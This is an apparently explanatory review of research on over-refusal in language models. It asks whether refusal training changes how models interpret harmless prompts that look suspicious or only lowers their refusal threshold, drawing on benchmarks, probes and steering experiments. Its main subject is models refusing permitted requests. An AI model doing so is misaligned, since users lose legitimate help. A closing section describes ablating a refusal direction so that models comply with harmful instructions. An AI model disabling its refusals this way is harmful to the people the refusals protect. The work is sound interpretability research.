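# Does refusal training change how language models interpret harmless but suspicious-looking prompts?

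## Background: over-refusal and the ways training could cause it

Over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a request that it should answer. A common example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which a programmer asks when a program has frozen. The question shares most of its words with "How do I kill a person?", which a model open to the public should decline. The Python question is a benign ambiguous prompt, meaning a harmless request whose wording or subject resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal occurs mostly on such prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that models refuse very few everyday prompts sampled at random.

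Developers first produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text. Further training turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Refusal training is any stage of that further training that teaches the model to decline. Its methods include imitation of example dialogues, preference optimisation (the model learns to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Such training might change how the model interprets the word "kill" in the Python question, or it might leave that interpretation unchanged and make the model more likely to decline. Both explanations are consistent with the same refusal rate, but they call for different fixes.

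### Measuring over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others involve a figure of speech, a video game, a definition, a historical event or a safe target such as weeds. They then made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The test needs the unsafe prompts because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

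In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A small chat model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with most of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals to lexical overfitting. In their account, words like "killing" probably appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the safety training data, and the model learned a crude rule of refusing prompts that contain them. They could not check this because Meta had published no details of the data. Some of their transcripts also fit a different account, in which the model refuses even though the harmless meaning is available to it, at least by the time it writes its answer. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first replied that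 it could not promote harmful activities, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. It also refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty while acknowledging that the setting was a video game.

XSTest soon became too easy for strong models, so Cui and colleagues automated prompt writing. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced harmful seed requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless prompts likely to trigger refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The resulting benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts and roughly 600 harmful ones. Its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains 1,319 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on it are far higher than in ordinary use. Some labels are wrong. If a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, about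 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse truly harmful prompts.

The current figures in the table below come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan sent these test sets and others to six production models in August 2026. Each model received each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only when two judge models agreed that it was one. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a set of harmful ones.

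| Refusals written by the model (%) | XSTest, safe | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

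These models now rarely refuse simple cases like the Python question, but they still over-refuse on the harder sets. The figures leave out requests that a separate classifier stopped before or during the model's answer. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked a further 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard and 34.6% of HarmBench. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That description fits the 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model itself refused better than the 23.6% that a user would see refused or blocked.

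Refusal rates vary more widely among open models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, some with a reasoning mode both on and off. With text alone, they refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Refusal rates also vary by subject. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, compared with 2.5% of those about unethical behaviour. Rates can be much higher in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials with benign biology research prompts, though these trials used only twelve prompts.

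Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* reports 0.836. One natural explanation is that models largely agree on which requests look more suspicious but differ in how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it.

### From the prompt to the first word of the answer

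A chat model receives the Python question as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software wraps these in a chat template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The row then passes through several dozen layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions. Each position can draw on the positions before it but not on those after it (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

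At the token "kill", then, the model's state cannot yet reflect the words "Python process". The request's last token, here the question mark, is the first position where the state can reflect the whole question. The template's tokens follow, ending in Llama 3.1 with a line break after the marker for the assistant's turn. At that last token, the model computes the first token of its answer. If the answer opens with "I can't", the model has begun to refuse, and any influence the question had on that choice reached the last position either directly or through the tokens in between. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates harmfulness mainly at the request's last token and refusal mainly at the template's tokens after it.

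### Methods for reading and changing internal states

The numbers that make up a model's internal states are its activations. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property of the input or behaviour varies. Researchers commonly find one by taking a difference in means: they run two groups of prompts through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer and position, and subtract. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, define the direction for correct refusals as

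r = μ(harmful and refused) − μ(harmless and answered),

where μ is the average activation over a group. This is the refusal direction, which raises or lowers refusal when researchers add or remove it. The recipe has a built-in weakness. The two groups differ in refusal, in harmfulness and often in vocabulary, and r can mix all of these. A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful, whether or not it refuses. To find one, researchers need prompts on which harm and refusal come apart, or a position where the model has registered the harm and not yet settled on refusing.

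Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see what behaviour changes. Ablation removes a direction's component, to see whether behaviour depends on it. With r scaled to length one, ablation replaces each activation vector h by

h − (h·r) r.

The dot product h·r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Maskey and colleagues build on Arditi and colleagues' (2024) finding that a single such direction controls refusal of harmful requests.

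A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They often report its quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To compare two versions of a model, they can train a new probe on the second version (a refit probe) or apply the first version's probe unchanged (a frozen probe). Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that a refit probe's success shows only that the information is present somewhere, while a frozen probe tests whether the old readout still works. If training has moved the information without destroying it, a refit probe can succeed where a frozen one fails.

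Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to name a property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look for features that respond to properties such as violence or refusal.

### Interpretation, weights and threshold

Suppose that a chat model refuses a prompt x whenever

w·h(x) > t.

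Here h(x) is the model's internal state for the prompt, w is a list of weights that determines which properties of the state count towards refusal, and t is a threshold. Refusal training could change h, so that the model interprets the prompt differently. It could change w, so that refusal depends on a different property, or t, so that the model refuses more readily.

If the Python question scores 0.4, the question about killing a person scores 0.9, and t is 0.5, the model answers the first and refuses the second. Training could make the model refuse both by lowering t to 0.3, or by raising the Python question's score to 0.6 while t stays at 0.5. The user sees the same false refusal in either case.

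With two prompts, setting the threshold at 0.7 easily fixes either fault, because it still separates 0.6 from 0.9. The difference between the faults is clearer with more prompts, so the next table has four harmless prompts and four harmful ones, including the original pair.

| State of the model | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | t | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
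| Before refusal training | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Threshold lowered | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless scores raised | 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless scores raised, then threshold raised | 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

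Lowering the threshold and raising the harmless scores give identical refusal rates. Resetting t to 0.5 fully fixes the lowered threshold, but it doesn't help once the harmless scores have risen. One harmless prompt then scores 0.65 and one harmful prompt scores 0.58, so any threshold that lets the harmless prompt through also lets the harmful one through. AUROC differs between the two cases because it depends on the order of the scores and not on t. It is 1 after the threshold change and 0.875 after the score change, where the harmful prompt has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs. The overlap between harmful and harmless scores causes the problem, since raising all eight scores by 0.2 would have had the same effect as lowering t by 0.2.

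A change in w can also raise the Python question's score to 0.6 without changing the model's state. Suppose h(x) consists of two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for how violent its wording is. The Python question has the state (0.2, 0.7), and the question about killing a person has (0.9, 0.9). Weights of (0.6, 0.4) give scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If training shifts the weights to (0.2, 0.8), the scores become 0.6 and 0.9. Lexical overfitting could be this shift in weights, or it could be a rise in the first number, where the model represents the request as more harmful. The two cases need different repairs. If the harm numbers are still 0.2 and 0.9, changing the weights can restore the original gap between the scores, but changing the threshold cannot.

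Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, measures part of this from behaviour alone. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises it, an observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two groups' evidence in units of their spread, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

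d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower c means readier refusal.

Zhang and colleagues' results for one open model, InternVL3.5-8B, show why a test needs both harmless and harmful requests. With its reasoning mode off, the model refused 31.5% of the harmless requests and 95.4% of the harmful ones. With the mode on, it refused 3.5% and 76.8%, respectively. By the formulas, d′ rose only from about 2.2 to 2.5 while c went from −0.60 to 0.54, so the model had mostly become more permissive towards all requests. The ninefold drop in refusals of harmless requests would, on its own, overstate the gain in discernment.

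System prompts have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, though the three frontier models received only about 30 requests each. A model's readiness to refuse can evidently change a lot without retraining. But d′ and c describe only the final score w·h(x) and its cutoff. A fall in d′ could come from a change in h or in w, and researchers have to look inside the model to tell which.

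The formula is a simplification. A real model draws its first token from a probability distribution after dozens of nonlinear layers, and it may weigh properties differently for questions about medicine than for questions about weapons. There is also no natural border between interpreting and deciding, so researchers choose the layer and position at which they read h(x). In an early layer, the model has yet to do much of the interpretation, and at the template's last token, the state may already contain the decision to refuse. A claim that training changed h must therefore specify the layer and position.

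### What each change predicts

If refusal training only moved the refusal threshold, a harmfulness probe fitted before training and then frozen should still give low scores to benign ambiguous prompts, including those the chat model now refuses. If training changed the interpretation, their scores should rise towards those of harmful prompts. In that case, if a probe refitted after training still separates the two groups, the information has moved to another direction; if it fails too, no linear readout can recover it. If training instead changed how much weight the refusal decision gives to different features, the frozen probe's scores would also stay the same, but among prompts with equal harmfulness scores, the model would refuse those with more violent wording more often.

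Steering can help further separate the possibilities. If training changed only the threshold, subtracting a modest amount of the refusal direction should stop the model from refusing the harmless prompts. It should still refuse most harmful ones, which score well above the threshold, and its answer to a direct question about whether a request is harmful should not change. If training changed the interpretation, the same subtraction should also make the model accept some harmful prompts. Moving the state at the request's last token towards the harmless side of the harmfulness direction should work better. That move would have little effect if training changed the weights, because the model would now give harmfulness little weight. In the two-number example with weights (0.2, 0.8), setting the Python question's harm to zero lowers its score only from 0.60 to 0.56, while setting its violent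 wording to zero lowers it to 0.04.

A moved threshold should also be easy to correct by retraining, since a few examples of compliance on almost any subject should reduce refusal on all subjects. Correcting changed interpretation or weights would require pairs of prompts that share their wording but differ in harm, like the contrastive examples Röttger and colleagues suggest, and training on prompts about violence might not help with prompts about privacy. Successful retraining is the weakest of these tests, though, because it can offset the original change without undoing it. For example, if refusal training raised the scores of harmless prompts, retraining could raise the threshold and leave the scores as they were, which would go unnoticed until the model complied with a harmful request.

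### Decodable, used and created

A probe with an AUROC near 1 is evidence that researchers can decode harmfulness from a model's states, but not that the model uses this information when deciding whether to refuse, or that refusal training created it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes show what the states carry and not what the model uses. High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Maskey and colleagues trained probes to tell wrongly refused requests from rightly refused ones and got very high accuracy from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. They concede that the two sets of texts came from different datasets and used different vocabulary, so the probes may have been sorting the requests by wording.

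Evidence that a model uses a direction in its activations comes from intervening on that direction. If ablating it makes refusals fall, the behaviour depends on something along that direction. Steering, which adds the direction to the activations, is somewhat weaker evidence, because a large enough addition can cause a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

Laubrock describes a clear case of models holding information that they do not use. In every model, probes could detect at or near ceiling whether a statement was true, even when it contained a negation. Several base models' answers did not reflect this information, but the training that turned them into chat models corrected the answers. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the same kind of training made answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34, although probes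 separated the texts well. The models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, which a threshold shift cannot cause. Neither task involves refusal, and the separation between representation and use was not complete. For negated statements, the representation of the statement itself contributed to the correction in the earlier layers, strongly in one of four models. Still, the results make it quite plausible that training could leave a model's interpretation of a request largely intact while changing how the model uses it.

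Showing that training created a property requires measurements from before and after. A harmfulness direction found in a chat model may already have existed in the base model. Comparing the two models helps, but the chat model has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and any of that could explain a difference. The cleanest test compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include refusal examples. Measurements of behaviour also need a baseline. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that, immediately after supervised refusal training, a model refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.0% of its unsafe ones. The comparison omits the model before that training, so it can't show how much of the 9.2% the training added.

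## Probes for harmfulness in models before and after refusal training

Researchers can train the same kind of probe on a base model and on the chat model made from it to see whether each separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the base model's internal states already separate them, refusal training did not create that distinction, although it may still have distorted it for ambiguous but harmless prompts. Such probes usually succeed on both models, but it is harder to tell whether they detect a representation of harm or only differences in wording, punctuation and style between the harmful and harmless test prompts.

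### Harmful and harmless prompts in base models

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of five families of open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. The harmful prompts came from the public collections AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. At each layer, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token and trained two simple classifiers on it, a linear one and a neural network with one hidden layer.

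Both classifiers performed near chance before the first layer. Their accuracy approached 80% after that layer and passed 95% a few layers later, in both base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that later training builds on them.

The near-chance result before the first layer, which they took as a sign that the classifiers were not overfitting, is weaker evidence than it looks. Attention has not yet moved any information at that point, so the last position holds only the last token, which in a chat template is the same for every prompt. The result rules out a giveaway in that token, but there could still be giveaways elsewhere in the prompt, which later layers can carry to the last position.

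Base and chat models did differ when the researchers mapped their states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar states near each other without using the labels. In most chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, while in base models they did not separate well. These maps mostly show the largest differences between prompts, so later training may have made the distinction more prominent even if a classifier could already find it in the base models.

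### Positive and negative words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer and lists the tokens the model would favour. In the middle layers of chat models (16 to 24 of 32 in Llama 2 7B), harmless prompts led to words such as "sure", "glad" and "steps", while harmful prompts led to words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal". The later layers turned these into the first token of an answer or a refusal. In the base models, both kinds of prompt led to the same neutral words, such as "answer".

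To measure how uniform the response to harmful prompts was, they took the five most favoured tokens for each prompt at a given layer, picked the five tokens that recurred most often across prompts, and averaged their frequencies:

C = (1/5) Σ f(t)/N,

where f(t) is the number of prompts, out of N, that have token t among their top five. Averaged over eight middle layers, C was 0.81 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which complied with none of the harmful requests, and 0.25 for Vicuna 7B, which complied with 11%. Across seven chat models the correlation between C and compliance was −0.52, which is weak support from so few models.

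The researchers call these words positive and negative emotion, but their word lists indicate whether the model is about to answer or refuse. In the rule w·h(x) > t, the state h would come from pretraining, and the weights w that connect it to refusal would come from later training. This comparison isn't enough to attribute the connection to refusal training in particular, because a base model also hasn't learned to open an answer with "Sure". Base models also sometimes refuse harmful requests, so part of the connection may already exist before later training.

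### Lexical and dataset shortcuts

An appendix to the same study weakens its main inference. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude 3 Opus. The topics were very similar, and the researchers thought a human reader would struggle to tell the sets apart. Average accuracy was between 94% and 97%, about as high as for distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Claude's prompts were somewhat longer (13.9 tokens on average, against 9.8), but the researchers could not say whether length explained the result. With random labels, average accuracy was below 68%, so the classifiers had found a real difference between the two models' prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts in the main experiment also had different authors, and that difference alone might produce an accuracy of 95%.

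Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this suspicion on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained probes on the last layer to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they identified between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. The detection rates depend on each probe's cutoff as well as on how it ranks the prompts, so a shift in the scale of the scores could explain part of the drop. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most of the original dataset pairings.

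They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes' accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Sentence form evidently affected the probes' judgments a great deal. Vocabulary affected them too, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

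Probes also performed similarly on base and chat models when they were trained on one set of harmful questions and tested on AdvBench. They got 33.1% right on the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 34.2% on the chat version. The figures were 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. Zhou and colleagues' finding that base and chat models perform similarly therefore holds up, but the probes on both versions got more than half of AdvBench wrong.

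These results don't show that the models lack a concept of harm, because a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, and that may not be harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each test set correctly.

### One model at 39 points in training

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi on the forum LessWrong, examines 39 saved versions of a single open model, Olmo 3 7B, from random initialisation through pretraining to the final chat model. The randomly initialised version is a useful check because it cannot represent harm.

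Researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, by subtracting the average activation on Alpaca instructions from the average on harmful prompts. They then used these directions as probes. On new prompts from the same sources, the probes already had an AUROC of about 0.9 when the model was near initialisation. Even random weights turn different tokens into different vectors, so a direction can separate the two groups by vocabulary before the model has learned anything.

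The researchers next used a language model to reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, which is still above chance. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording had clearly not removed every cue.

Wang and colleagues' altered prompts gave a stricter control. When Pace and colleagues compared harmful prompts with their "bread" counterparts, the randomly initialised model scored near chance and AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. This is better evidence that the model learns something about harm, though it may not learn much. A model that had learned only which words are dangerous would still distinguish a "bomb" prompt from a "bread" one. The Python question is a harder test because it still contains the dangerous word.

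The high early scores returned with the rephrased harmless prompts, because those prompts differed from the harmful ones in sentence form. Rephrasing removed one cue and introduced another, so the recovery in the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' probes may overstate how much the original phrasing mattered.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, changed the harmfulness directions more than any other step between checkpoints. The shift appeared for all seven kinds of harm and largely persisted through preference optimisation and into the final model. It may reflect a general reorganisation of the model's states rather than a change specific to harm, because the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved at the same points in training. Directions from about 80,000 steps into pretraining onwards still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model,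 and the chat model's directions worked on pretraining checkpoints from about the same point. However, those tests used the original prompts, which still contained shortcuts.

Steering showed a clearer difference between stages. Pace and colleagues added directions from six checkpoints to the final chat model, which refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions without steering. The earliest directions made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about 100,000 steps onwards changed refusal modestly in the expected way. Directions taken after supervised fine-tuning had much stronger effects, and even small additions could raise refusal sharply. Subtracting directions lowered refusal far less than adding them raised it.

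A direction computed from a chat model's activations probably mixes harmfulness with refusal. This could account for its stronger effect, so that effect doesn't necessarily show that fine-tuning built a better representation of harm. The modest effect of the pretraining directions is more informative, because it suggests that the chat model still uses something the base model had learned, whether that is the harm of a request or only the wording that usually goes with it.

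### Why AdvBench and Alpaca are a poor test

AdvBench consists of direct instructions to do harm, while Alpaca contains instructions like "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that responded only to alarming words could separate the two almost perfectly, yet it would give "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" similar scores. Separating these datasets therefore doesn't show whether the model interprets harmless but suspicious-looking prompts correctly.

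The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to meaning. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

Adding XSTest's safe prompts doesn't solve the problem if the harmful prompts still come from AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer's earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), compared AdvBench with XSTest's safe prompts in base and chat versions of two small Qwen models and reported an AUROC of 1.000 in every case. The method read the state at the last token, and the paper doesn't mention removing punctuation, so the full stops may well have contributed to this result. The paper itself suggests that AdvBench's narrow sentence template could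 explain why its prompts clustered so tightly.

The later paper removed the punctuation and tested four model families. A direction fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca still separated three sets of harmful prompts from XSTest's safe prompts, with average AUROCs between 0.975 and 0.998. Although XSTest's safe prompts have alarming wording, they were easier to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca instructions were. For HarmBench, for example, the AUROC was 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca. If the direction tracked harm, or even the appearance of harm, XSTest should have been at least as hard to separate as Alpaca. Sentence form may explain the difference, since XSTest consists largely of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of instructions.

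### Matched prompts in base and chat models

A test of over-refusal would use safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. XSTest supplies such prompts, with deliberately varied vocabulary and syntax within each prompt type. Researchers would test the probe on prompt types left out of its training, and compare it with a text-only classifier to measure how well wording alone separates safe from unsafe prompts. On the chat model, they would try both a frozen and a refit probe. They would also record which safe prompts the chat model refuses and check whether those prompts had moved towards the probe's harmful side after refusal training.

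Tsatsos (2026) did most of this work in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest prompts in four base models, using the average hidden state over the last eight tokens, and always tested them on a safe prompt type and its unsafe contrast that were both held out from training. Tsatsos then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the developers' chat versions of those models. In a second test, Tsatsos trained probes on all of XSTest and ran them on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and its harmful ones.

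| AUROC | XSTest: base model | XSTest: frozen probe on chat model | XSTest: refit probe on chat model | OR-Bench: base model | OR-Bench: frozen probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.747 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.702 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.851 |

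The best text-only classifier reached 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe. Base models therefore seem to carry information that separates "kill a Python process" from "kill a person", beyond what a simple classifier can get from the words. The frozen probes worked about as well on the chat models. Cao and colleagues similarly found that frozen probes kept nearly all their separation on XSTest pairs after further fine-tuning of chat models. The refit probes did slightly better than the frozen ones, so if anything, training made the two groups easier to separate.

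The frozen probes held up even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 34° between the base and chat models. A little geometry explains why. Suppose that the scores of the two groups form equal bell curves and that the old probe fails only because the direction has turned by an angle θ. It then keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which gives

AUROC(frozen) = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUROC(refit))),

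where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a share. A rotation of 30° would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to about 0.92. A change of direction can thus look dramatic and have little effect on what a probe can read. Rotation isn't specific to harm either. When Tsatsos examined reasoning models distilled from the same base models (trained to imitate a stronger model's answers), directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", had rotated by comparable amounts.

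Gemma 3 may be an exception. Llorente-Saguer measured a rotation of 73° between the harmfulness directions of the 1-billion-parameter base and chat models, compared with 17° to 39° in three other families. On the chat model, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922, while a refit direction had 0.979. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75% to 18%. The chat model's activations still contained information about harmfulness, but the base model's direction no longer detected it well. Still, its AUROC was much higher than the 0.72 or so that the formula predicts for this angle. The angle may exaggerate the change, because Tsatsos found that a few very large coordinates can dominate angles between unscaled activations.

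Two other studies compare base and chat models. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained probes on base models' answers to questions about people and other entities. Many of these probes also predicted what the chat versions would say when a jailbreak overcame their refusal to answer. Chat training restricted what the models said without erasing the underlying information. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) argues that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. Safety classifiers were more accurate at later layers in the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B but showed no significant trend in the base version. This evidence is weak because accuracy varied by only about three percentage points between layers and the confidence interval for the base model's trend was very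 wide.

Tsatsos's results fit the view that refusal training leaves the interpretation of most prompts intact, but they don't show whether this holds for the prompts that chat models wrongly refuse. The study did not measure refusals, and it ran the chat models on plain text without their chat template. AUROC also stays the same if all scores rise equally, and it changes little if only a few prompts' scores change. If training raised the scores of ten of the 250 safe prompts from below those of every unsafe prompt to above them all, AUROC would fall by only 0.04, and small improvements on other prompts could offset that drop.

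The results on OR-Bench were weaker. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' margin over it shrank to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, though it was still 0.20 for Qwen2.5 32B. At their default cutoff, the base models' probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the hard harmless prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of those prompts may be mislabeled, and probes trained on 450 short sentences may transfer poorly to a different style. But it remains possible that base models represent many benign ambiguous prompts as rather harmful before any refusal training.

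When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, the share of hard harmless prompts they flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. This distillation mainly taught reasoning, so a rise in a frozen probe's scores after refusal training would not show that the refusal examples caused it.

### Implications for repair

If models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests before refusal training, a repair can change how refusal depends on that distinction without teaching the model which requests are harmful. That favours training on matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts over generic examples of helpful answers.

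*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this approach. It reports that safety training teaches models to refuse in response to harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as a description of an ordinary event or a plea for help. Models refused less often as these parts were reworded to be less like the original requests. A model can evidently learn such associations even if it could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests reasonably well.

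A frozen probe from the base model could help developers check whether a repair has changed the model's decision whether to refuse or its interpretation of the prompt. But they would have to set the probe's cutoff separately for each kind of prompt. In Tsatsos's tests, a cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful ones.

How well the base model distinguishes harmless from harmful requests also limits what this kind of repair can achieve. If its representations of the two overlap, as they may on OR-Bench, restoring the original weights would still leave some false refusals. Developers would then have to improve the representations by training on examples from the subjects where the overlap is greatest.

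## Refusal directions moved between base and chat models

Probes don't show whether a model uses its information about harm when it refuses. To test this, researchers compute a refusal direction in one model, add it to or remove it from the activations of another, and count the refusals. If a chat model's direction changes how often the base model refuses, the base model already had some of the mechanism for refusing. If the base model's direction doesn't change how often the chat model refuses, training has changed something, though not necessarily how the model interprets requests.

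### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, at every layer and every template token after the request. They tested these candidate directions on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

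They then ablated this direction at every layer and token position so that the models could not represent it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, and ablation removed most of these refusals. In a comparison of methods on Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

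Ablation does more than block stock phrases, since Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence after ablation when a user asked for one. But Arditi and colleagues chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so their results show that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one, and later studies have found several.

### Harm or refusal

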